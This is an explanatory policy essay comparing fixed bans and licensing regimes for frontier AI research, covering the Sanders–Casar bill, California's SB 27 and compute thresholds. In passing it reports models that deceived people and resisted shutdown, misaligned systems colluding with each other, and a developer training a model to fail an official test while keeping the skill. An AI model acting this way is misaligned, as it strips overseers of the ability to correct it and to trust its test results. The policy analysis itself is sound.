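# Fixed prohibitions and regulation-only approaches to governing high-risk AI research

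## What the two designs are and what they govern

Proposals for governing dangerous AI research follow two designs. A *prohibition*, or red line, bans a type of work or system in advance, whatever safeguards the developer offers. A *regulation-only regime* sets conditions on AI work and may refuse individual cases, but bans no type of work in advance. Both designs had prominent supporters in the United States in the autumn of 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks). At the end of November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation that would inspect and slow the companies building frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) without forbidding them to continue.

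### One project under both designs

A company's researchers might have an idea for a training method that would teach a model to design and run machine-learning experiments without help. They try it on small models first, which takes a few people a few weeks and costs little. This stage, finding new methods, is *research*. If the small models do well, the company uses much of a data centre for a months-long training run that produces one particular large model. This stage is *development*. *Deployment* means putting the model to use. It often begins with *internal deployment*, in which staff use the model on the company's own code and experiments before any customer has used it. Public release comes last.

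A prohibition on systems that can automate AI research would stop this project at the training run, or earlier if the rule also covered methods. The company could not lawfully set out to build such a model, or keep a model built for another purpose that unexpectedly developed the ability. The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is about as broad. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but detailed opinion piece, the bill covers developing, deploying, possessing, and funding such a system, and counts internal use as deployment.

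A regulation-only regime would probably not restrict the idea or the small experiments. Before the big training run, the company might have to file a plan or a risk assessment. After training, outside evaluators might test the model, and the law might make the company wait before using it for further AI research. Release might need an official's approval, and after release the company would have to report serious incidents. Any of these steps could delay the project, and one or two could end it. But the officials would be judging this particular model and this company's precautions.

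### Refusing a case and forbidding a class

Suppose the company runs the model on machines with no internet connection, lets outside evaluators work on site, and demonstrates that its staff can shut the model down at any moment. Under *licensing*, which requires the company to get an authority's permission for each project or model before going ahead, these precautions count in its favour. If the authority still refuses, the company can apply again later with a better proposal. Under a prohibition, the precautions make no difference, and the company has to get the law changed or show that its model falls outside the forbidden class.

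Both kinds of rule are old. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, recall that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after they had caused a few deaths. Adding a warning label could not make them legal to sell. Cars kill far more people, but manufacturers may sell them, subject to safety testing.

Regulation-only approaches range from voluntary review to the power to refuse. The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 is at the weak end, because it set up federal reviews of new frontier models that companies may decline. At the strong end, an official can stop a project. Randolph and Rotenberg argue that an impact assessment has no real consequence unless "no go" is a possible result, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports Amodei's position in June. If a regulator refused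 every application, the effect would be a ban, even though the statute prohibited nothing. Something a little like this may already be happening. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims in its blueprint for federal law that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, American developers face refusals without a published ban or published conditions.

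Some prohibitions also work like regulation. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on certain uses and behaviours of AI, and it would require developers to prove before deployment that their systems will not cross them. In principle a company could meet that requirement through better engineering, so a model that reliably refuses to help with a bioweapon could be sold. The essay compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure before switching anything on, which is licensing with a very high standard of proof. How strict that standard is matters more than whether the rule is called a prohibition or a licence. The essay says developers "probably" cannot supply the proof for many current language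 models, so for now the requirement would block the same systems as a ban. The two would differ only if someone learned how to build a system that passes. A ban on superintelligence would still apply in that case, because it forbids the system itself, whatever the evidence of its good behaviour.

### Bans on research, on building and on using

People use the word "ban" for rules that apply at different stages. Most bans already in force concern use. The European Union's AI Act, as Randolph and Rotenberg describe it, forbids social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The imaginary company could still research, train and sell its model as planned, and the law would apply only when somebody used the model for one of the listed purposes.

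A ban on building applies earlier and to different people. Sanders and Casar write in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that no person or entity may "develop or deploy" superintelligent systems. Both verbs apply to systems. A mathematician who writes a new idea on a whiteboard or describes it in a paper has not built one, so a ban on building can leave a good deal of research lawful.

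Bans on research, which are much rarer, target the idea itself, or at least the experiments that would show whether it works. The clearest modern example is a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, that would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. The case for such bans is that a published method is hard to withdraw, and that once a method is cheap enough, too many people can use it for a ban on building to be monitored. The case against them is that they restrict scientists' work long before anyone has made anything dangerous.

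The OECD-site essay distinguishes bans on unacceptable *uses*, which bind the people who operate a system, from bans on unacceptable *behaviours*, which bind the people who design it. For example, a ban on impersonation as a use prohibits a fraudster from using a model to imitate someone's voice, even though the model can do it. A ban on impersonation as a behaviour requires the developer to build a model that will not claim to be human, even when a user instructs it to, and that resists "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round its restrictions. Behaviour bans are far harder to comply with because the developer is responsible for how the model responds to anything a user might type.

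Rules can also treat internal and external deployment differently. California's SB 27, a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would let a large developer sell a new frontier model to customers immediately but bar the developer from using it to automate its own frontier AI research for a set period. This reverses the order familiar from drug approval and aircraft certification, and it makes sense only if the developer may be the most dangerous user of its own new model.

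### What makes the research high-risk

Nobody in this debate is worried about most AI research. Axios reports that Amodei's June proposal would require testing for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development. Other proposals add chemical and nuclear weapons, but both sides list largely the same risks.

In automated AI research, AI systems take over the work of improving AI. When the improved systems carry out the next round, and their successors the round after that, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI. An experiment on training methods hurts no one directly, but the fear is that dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them or agree on rules. There is already some evidence of acceleration. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's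 models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Reason notes that Casar posted "Ban RSI" a day later. The estimate means that some legislators want to ban ordinary work at a leading laboratory, though it covers only one company and well-specified tasks and does not establish a runaway process.

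Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not choose and that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The OECD-site essay cites models that have behaved deceptively and resisted shutdown or modification. It also identifies autonomous self-replication, in which an AI system copies or improves itself without human approval, as a danger that can be given a clear technical definition. People disagree about how far current misbehaviour foreshadows a system that nobody can stop, and this dispute explains much of the disagreement between supporters of the two designs.

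With biological, chemical and cyber attacks, the danger may come from a user whose requests the model follows exactly. Policy writers use the term *uplift* for the extra ability a person gains from the model, compared with what they could do without it. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the capacity to uplift the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons is one of the traits that would put a system under the Sanders–Casar ban. The skills involved overlap with useful ones. A model that finds holes in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them, and knowledge of how viruses spread is also useful to vaccine designers.

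These dangers appear at different stages. Outsiders can misuse a model only after the company gives them access or somebody steals a copy, so testing before release is early enough for most misuse. Automated research takes place inside the company, and a model might escape its developers' control there too, weeks before release. A rule that first applies at public launch would miss both, so recent proposals of either design emphasize training and internal use.

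### Training compute and FLOP

A rule about training has to identify the models it covers before anyone knows what those models can do. Lawmakers usually turn to *training compute*, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, FLOP. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 400 trillion operations a second, one chip would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand chips would need about a month.

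A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. SB 27 sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would exempt the first of those two models but not the second. A company can work out whether a model will exceed the threshold before spending the money to train it. However, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year as methods improve. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but in *Analyzing SB 27* the exemption for models below the threshold is one of their main concerns. They think a newly trained model below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that would remain available under a delay of several months. A company could then automate its research with small models without being subject to the rule.

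A rule can also limit compute itself. SB 27 would cap the percentage of a very large developer's compute that goes to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. Such a cap makes the company choose which experiments to run without forbidding any particular one.

### How the live proposals combine the designs

Most proposals combine the two designs. The Sanders–Casar bill is the best-known AI prohibition proposed in American politics, but it would permanently ban only superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Other advanced systems would face a temporary pause and then need federal approval before deployment. The EU's AI Act bans a list of uses and also requires frontier developers to report incidents, a duty described in LawAI's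 *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Some opponents of a ban also mix the two designs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet one of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limit would be a waiting period, a small, temporary prohibition during which a company could not use its new model to build the next one, whatever safeguards it had in place.

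Some proposals come closer to pure regulation. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, relies on transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Senator Josh Hawley's S.2938, from September 2025, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced systems. It bans nothing, but the text on congress.wiki requires the programme to draw up options, including nationalization, for "preventing or managing" superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. By contrast, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026.

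| Proposal | What it governs | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US Congress) | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; other advanced AI | Prohibition, with licensing for other advanced AI |
| MIRI draft agreement (international) | Large training runs and some AI research | Prohibition, with supervision of smaller training runs |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (international) | Unacceptable uses and behaviours of AI | Prohibition |
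| SB 27 (California) | Share of compute for frontier research; internal use of new models | Regulation, with a temporary ban on one use |
| Amodei's five principles (US) | Testing, inspection and pace of frontier development | Regulation, with a temporary ban on one use |
| Great American AI Act (US Congress, draft) | Transparency, incident reports and audits at frontier developers | Regulation-only |
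| S.2938 (US Congress) | Federal evaluation of advanced AI | Regulation-only |

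## When a fixed rule beats case-by-case judgement

Legal scholars compared fixed rules with case-by-case judgement long before anyone proposed banning an AI system. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a *rule* because the legislature decides in advance how fast is too fast, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard* because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the total costs of the two.

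Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because somebody has to study the conduct and settle the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people have to guess what a court would think and courts have to work out the answer again in each case. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when the conduct is frequent and much the same each time. If a rule costs $1 million more to draft than a standard and saves $1,000 per case, it pays for itself after a thousand cases. Speeding produces that many cases in less than a day, while conduct that occurs ten times a year would take a century.

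A handful of companies do frontier AI research, and each large training run differs from the one before. Kaplow's reasoning favours standards for activity this rare and varied. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reaches a similar view by drawing on the literature on industrial safety. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one particular system is safe enough. The paper argues for safety cases over precise rules because the field changes quickly and is poorly understood, and because the few developers involved can afford the work. It accepts rules where the risks are better understood, and suggests that regulators could replace safety cases with rules as knowledge becomes more settled.

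In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend much the same sequence, starting with broad principles and close oversight and adding more specific rules later. They list the assumptions behind this advice and concede that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions fail. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, which is in tension with their assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both may be true of a regulator who knows slightly less than the companies, but one who cannot tell a sound safety case from a merely well-written one would do better with a crude rule that officials can enforce without understanding the model.

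Standards have a further weakness where harm is irreversible, because a court gives a standard its content only after somebody has acted. Under liability for AI accidents, for example, a judge would decide whether a company took reasonable care only after it had released a model and something had gone wrong. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out beforehand what it means. If an accident kills a great many people, the verdict comes too late to help them, and the damages may exceed everything the company owns. *AI red lines*, a 2025 World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others, accepts that penalties after the fact might not be enough for high-stakes uses of AI.

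Licensing avoids this problem because an official judges each project before it goes ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a scheme for frontier AI, called *approval regulation*, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A firm could not market a model, or in some cases develop it, until experiments on that model had satisfied the regulator. Kaplow's distinction does not exactly match the one between prohibitions and regulation, because a licensing authority can apply precise tests and a legislature can write a ban as vague as "no dangerous AI". The strongest alternative to a precise ban is to judge each project in advance, and the value of doing so depends on how often the official is wrong.

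### A hundred projects

In a hypothetical example, developers propose 100 frontier projects, of which five would each cause a loss L and the other 95 would each bring a benefit B. A licensing body that examines them all stops 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly refuses 10% of the harmless ones. On average, society then suffers a loss of 0.5L and misses out on benefits of 9.5B. A ban that everybody obeys prevents all five losses but gives up the full 95B.

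cost of licensing = 0.5L + 9.5B

cost of a perfectly kept ban = 95B

The ban is better only if 95B is less than 0.5L + 9.5B, which simplifies to L > 171B. If each harmless project is worth $1 billion, a dangerous one has to do more than $171 billion of damage to justify the ban. A pandemic like Covid-19 would do many times that much damage, while NotPetya, one of the costliest cyberattacks on record, did roughly $10 billion.

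If 10% of projects, dangerous and harmless alike, evade the ban and none evade licensing, then on average 0.5 dangerous projects go ahead under either policy. The ban still gives up 85.5 of the 95 benefits, so its total loss is 0.5L + 85.5B. Licensing loses 76B less, however large L is, because the ban no longer prevents more catastrophes than licensing does.

The assumption that nobody evades licensing is generous. A developer with a harmless project has a reason to apply for a licence but none to come forward under a ban, so licensing probably does attract more cooperation. But a developer who expects a refusal has a motive to hide under either system. If a share *e* of all projects skips licensing, the number of dangerous projects that go ahead rises to 0.5 + 4.5*e*, because the licensing body never sees the ones that skip it. If 10% still evade the ban, the ban is better when L exceeds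 (76 + 9.5*e*)B ÷ (4.5*e*).

| Share evading the ban | Share evading licensing | The ban is better if |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | L > 171B |
| 10% | None | Never |
| 10% | 5% | L > 340B |
| 10% | 10% | L > 171B |
| 10% | 20% | L > 87B |

If the evasion rate is the same under both regimes, the break-even point returns to exactly 171B, because evasion then removes the same share of projects from each and leaves the comparison among the remaining projects unchanged.

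Evaders are unlikely to be a random sample, though. Suppose that one of the five dangerous developers skips licensing and everyone else applies. The licensing body misses 10% of the other four, so 1.4 dangerous projects go ahead on average, and a ban that 10% of projects evade is better once L exceeds about 84B. If the same developer would also defy the ban and everyone else would obey it, the ban is better only once L exceeds about 214B. How many developers could hide a large project depends on verification and cannot be inferred from the size of L.

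The accuracy of the licensing body matters as much as evasion. If it stops only half the dangerous projects, a ban that everyone obeys is better once L exceeds 34B. If it stops 99% of them, the ban is better only once L exceeds 1,710B. Two people can therefore agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about the ban because only one of them trusts current model tests.

### Harmless work inside the line, dangerous work outside it

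The ban in the example stops every project, but real bans are narrower. Suppose the wording covers all five dangerous projects and only 20 of the 95 harmless ones. If everybody obeys, the loss is 20B, and the ban beats licensing once L exceeds 21B, far below the 171B needed for the full ban. But if the wording misses one of the five dangerous projects, that project can legally go ahead, with the same effect as if its developer had evaded the ban. Licensing lets through only half a dangerous project, so the ban is then worse at any L.

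A rule can prohibit harmless conduct (over-inclusion) or permit harmful conduct (under-inclusion), and critics often treat these errors as inherent in rules. Kaplow separates a law's level of detail from whether it is a rule or a standard, since a legislature can make a rule as detailed as its target requires and a court can apply a standard crudely. However, writing a detailed rule takes money and knowledge, and legislators lack that knowledge when the technology is new.

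OpenAI's GPT-2 shows how badly misplaced a limit can be when it is set early. In 2019 the company withheld the full version of this language model for nine months because it feared misuse, a reasonable fear given the evidence at the time. If a legislature had acted on that fear by banning any more capable model, the ban would have covered GPT-3 and nearly every useful language model since.

Russell and the other contributors to the World Economic Forum article propose that a good red line should forbid behaviour that is clear enough to measure and obviously unacceptable, and should hold across places and times. Several of their own candidates do not meet all three criteria. For example, "No advising on weapons of mass destruction" is obviously right but hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge. "No self-replication" is easier to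 define.

One candidate for a fixed rule is a ban on full recursive self-improvement, in which people no longer have enough occasions to oversee the process. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of drastic intervention, argued in September 2026 that this closed loop is the point to watch, and that it is a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He did not propose a ban, but he welcomed a statement by OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that the company should not pursue it until it can do so safely. If it is indeed not happening today, a ban would stop very little existing work and forgo only future benefits. But a company can approach the closed loop by removing one human check at a time.

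### Erosion, lobbying and competition

Case-by-case judgement also handles gradual change poorly, because a regulator may approve a long series of small steps that nobody would have approved as one large step. If each new model is 5% riskier than the last one approved, every application looks like a minor change, yet after thirty approvals the risk has more than quadrupled. A fixed rule stops the series at a point that somebody chose before anyone had a financial stake in it.

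However, the regulator makes this mistake only because it compares each model with its predecessor. An official who held every application to the same risk ceiling would also stop the series, without banning any class of work. But that requires a measure of risk precise enough to detect a 5% change, and nobody has one for AI. A rule based on something visible, such as whether a human approves each training run, is cruder but harder to break without noticing.

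Licensing also gives companies a new occasion to lobby with every application, and officials depend on the applicants for much of what they know. A ban moves most of the lobbying to the drafting stage and later amendments, where more people are watching, but does not end it. Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton, and Narayanan describe two American examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings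 and executive action later rolled those restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

Kapoor and Narayanan see the history as a warning against restricting technology, and they are surely right about encryption. The history is also evidence that a restriction doesn't last just because it is fixed. Encryption was valuable and easy to copy, and the restrictions on it gave way within about a decade. Methods for training AI are also valuable and easy to copy. Large data centres are valuable but hard to hide, which is a reason to expect restrictions on training runs to last longer than restrictions on ideas.

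Competition also weakens voluntary caution. *Certified Safe* lists "safety skimping due to intense competition" among the reasons for regulating frontier AI. A company that delays a model for another month of tests may lose customers to one that does not. Any rule that binds every competitor relieves this pressure, whether it is a licensing requirement or a ban. A ban also assures each company that its rivals face the same terms, whereas under licensing it may suspect that a rival found a more lenient examiner. However, a ban raises the reward for cheating, because a company that alone breaks it has no competitors.

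### A point on which rivals can agree

Fixed lines may also help rivals who do not trust one another. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of poison gas, which the main European armies of the Second World War did not use against each other on the battlefield. Both sides could recognize "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which each side would have answered in its own favour. Schelling called such obvious points of agreement *focal points*.

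Some proposed AI limits would be easier for rival governments to agree on than others. Two governments that distrust each other have no particular reason to settle on 10²⁵ FLOP rather than twice as much. A rule that no AI system trains its successor without human approval marks a difference in kind, and negotiators could state it in one sentence. A licensing standard such as "acceptable risk" gives rivals the least clear common limit, because each would apply it to its own companies.

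A fixed limit on AI research would also be harder to verify than the limit on gas. Soldiers would have known at once if the enemy had broken the limit on gas. An outsider can see that a data centre is drawing power, but can tell little from that about what the chips are computing. A focal point helps rivals decide what to promise, but they still need a way to check that the promise is kept. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a September 2026 panel, competition between developers, and between the United States and China, makes a simple pause "increasingly difficult to imagine".

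### Precaution and its own risks

The hundred-project example needs numbers, and nobody has reliable ones for catastrophic AI risk. The *precautionary principle* is meant for that situation. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI. It opposes the view of the legal scholar John McGinnis that the concrete benefits of AI outweigh remote risks and that the case against regulating for existential risk is "overwhelming".

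*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law requires only a cost-effectiveness test, not a cost-benefit test. A cost-benefit test determines whether a measure is worth its cost, while a cost-effectiveness test takes the goal as settled and identifies the least costly way to reach it. The paper adds that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, does not insist on a cost-benefit test where the damage could be catastrophic, and asks only that regulators choose the least costly means.

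That is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but a weaker one for a ban. The principle supports a ban only if no milder measure would reduce the danger as much, so it favours licensing if licensing would work equally well. Supporters of a ban therefore need to argue that tests or safeguards would fail, as well as that the danger is large.

The standard objection to precaution is that it carries risks too. A ban that delays a medicine leads to deaths, even though nobody can name the patients. A ban might also drive research to less careful developers, or stop safety researchers from studying the systems that most need study. Taken literally, a principle that forbids every action that might lead to catastrophe would also forbid a ban, because the ban might lead to one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and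 Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters "much worse" if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity. One of their concerns is that limiting AI to a few approved firms would concentrate the market.

Defenders of precaution can reply that a society can usually have a delayed technology later, but may get no second chance if it loses control of a dangerous one. This asymmetry is real but smaller than it sounds, because people who die during the delay cannot benefit later, and a ban without workable conditions for lifting it may make the loss permanent. On waiting for better evidence before regulating at all, *Radical Optionality* observes that uncertainty makes delay tempting, "but delay carries its own risks". The asymmetry does support spending money now to keep later choices open, for example by building the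 capacity to inspect and stop a training run before anyone is sure that the government will need it.

### Resilience first, and failures without recovery

Some researchers think both designs focus too heavily on the companies that build AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they launched the research organization STABL in November. They chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the *bottlenecks*, such as regulation and organizational habit, that slow its effects. Many AI executives score high on the first measure and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to sweep the bottlenecks away. The three find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing down AI capabilities as the main way to keep people safe,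 fall in the same corner. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They prioritise reforming institutions and building *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They write that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

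The May essay gives the practical case for this view. It calls the attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Nuclear controls were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. According to the essay, AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. If a restriction delays the spread by only a few months, a government should use that time to prepare. It could pay researchers to find security holes in the software of hospitals and power grids, or require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Such measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they would still work if dangerous models became cheap to train. Kapoor and Narayanan count licences for every new model among the extraordinary interventions they distrust, so their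 argument weighs against strict licensing nearly as much as against a ban.

They acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it needs money from the legislature and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government has a poor record at both. A restriction on a few companies is much easier to impose. In practice, it may be the only protection that governments put in place, even if some people get around it.

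Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. Screening DNA orders makes a biological attack harder, and better patching protects hospitals, but neither does much about a system that its own developers can no longer correct. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, made this objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to the earlier essay. Investing in defence works if defenders control their own AI systems. If the attacker's and the defender's systems are both misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, "then there is no defense". In the group's scenario, American and Chinese systems built to counter each other make a deal.

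The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that nobody can quantify. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment "speculative", because the true risk might be zero, and had argued that numerical estimates of it are too poorly grounded to guide policy. The AI Futures Project replies that governments already take seriously other risks with the same problem, and that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if safety were certain. It cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. It also cites early March 2020, when some commentators thought a Covid-19 pandemic was too uncertain to plan for.

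Societies recovered from Covid-19 even though it killed millions of people, but where no recovery is possible, the averages in the hundred-project example become misleading. The licensing body lets through half a dangerous project on average, but the chance that it lets through at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, if its errors are independent. After ten such batches, the chance is above 99%. The benefits of successful projects can make up for a recoverable loss. If the loss ends the society, nobody is left to receive those benefits, and a licensing body that catches 90% of dangerous projects is nowhere near good enough.

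A ban that 10% of developers evade at random lets through at least one dangerous project with the same 41% probability. People who fear an unrecoverable failure therefore have a strong reason to want a regime that lets almost no dangerous projects through, whatever its design, but no reason to prefer a leaky ban to careful licensing.

Whether such a failure is close enough to plan for depends partly on progress in AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but think most evaluations overstate progress towards it, because they use tasks whose results are easy to check. When they and their collaborators had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models to get an early warning. The AI Futures Project fears that certainty "might come too late", and an early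 warning helps only if a government can stop a project in the time that remains.

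## How a prohibition defines what is forbidden

A government can enforce a ban only if someone can show that a project falls within it. The ban's wording therefore determines how early officials can act and how much harmless work they stop. Drafters have five main ways to define forbidden AI.

| Definition by | Example | Evidence of a breach | When the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An AI system has disabled a national government | The damage | After the harm |
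| Capability | The system outperforms people at most tasks | Test results set against human scores | Late in training or after it |
| Precursor trait | The system can automate AI research | Tests, and records of the developer's own use | After training, but ideally before anyone builds something worse |
| Training compute | Training took 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Plans and records of chip use | Before or during training |
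| Activity | Staff let AI choose and run AI experiments without approval | Logs, plans and testimony | Once the work starts |

### What each definition catches and misses

A ban on outcomes is the easiest kind to prove someone has broken. If an AI system shuts down a country's power grid, investigators have a real event to trace, and no harmless project breaks the rule. But such a ban leaves a dangerous project legal until it causes the harm. Drafters therefore tend to write "can cause" instead of "causes", and the prosecutor then has to prove that a system could do something it hasn't done. Nobody can let a model try to overthrow a government to find out whether it could, so the evidence would have to come from simulations and from smaller things the model had done. Expert witnesses could interpret the same results differently.

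A prohibition that defines forbidden models by their capability can be applied by testing them, but someone still has to choose the tests and the people to compare the models with. Suppose a model takes 100 tests and beats the average adult on 80 of them, but the best specialist on only 30. It exceeds human performance on most tasks by the first comparison and falls well short by the second. The result also depends on whether tasks or fields are counted. A model might beat specialists on 9,000 of 10,000 tasks because most of them are mathematics and programming, yet lead in only three of twenty fields. Either way of counting would allow a model that is mediocre at most things but brilliant at designing viruses. The test results also come after the model is built, so a company could learn that it had committed an offence only once the work was finished.

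Banning precursor traits lets officials act sooner, because they can test existing models for them. A legislature might ban models that can hack into computers, on the theory that a superintelligence would need that skill. Because the ban relies on that theory, it will cover some systems that would never lead to anything worse, and it might miss a superintelligence that develops without any of the listed traits. Developers can also design around the ban. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 identified many rifles by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount, and manufacturers were soon selling similar rifles without those features. An AI company could likewise train a model to fail the official test while keeping most of the underlying skill.

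Training compute gives companies the clearest notice of what is forbidden, but it measures the size of a training run and only loosely predicts what the model will be able to do. Senator Hawley's S.2938 covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, ten times the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill. Neither number marks a known boundary between safe and dangerous models. S.2938 does let the Secretary of Energy write a different definition if Congress approves it.

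A definition by activity specifies what people may not do, as the EU's bans on particular uses of AI do. Such a rule can apply before any dangerous system exists, and a manager can usually tell whether the company is following it. However, it misses developers who reach the same result by a method the drafters did not anticipate. It can also cover routine work. Engineers have used software to search for good training settings for many years, and a ban on automating AI research, read literally, could cover a student who runs such a search overnight on a small model.

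### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill (S.5493 in the Senate) combines several of these methods. Its sponsors announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

The Sanders ban covers any system that meets either part of its definition of superintelligence. The first part covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the second part and still be ordinary at most tasks. A model that only helps a human attacker would probably meet neither.

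The wording of the first part seems to have changed during September. Sanders and Casar's early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, Astra may have met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence when it was released.

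According to Stan's account of the bill as introduced and the Associated Press report by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, a system must outperform people to meet this part of the definition. A model that only equals people would therefore fall outside it. The early summary also covered any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Without such wording, a developer could disable an ability before an inspection and restore it afterwards.

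As well as superintelligence itself, the bill outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which, as Reason quotes the text, means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and identifies hacking into computers as another. Roll Call reports three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The sponsors' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), names it among the "dangerous abilities" that the bill would ban. ABC News describes the bill more simply, as a permanent ban on superintelligence, and leaves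 out the precursor clause.

The bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six traits. Banning all four activities closes some obvious loopholes, such as paying another firm to do the training, but it also affects organizations that had no part in developing the system. A university with a downloaded copy of a forbidden model on its servers possesses it, and a pension fund that buys new shares in the developer might be funding it. Neither is able to test the model for the traits.

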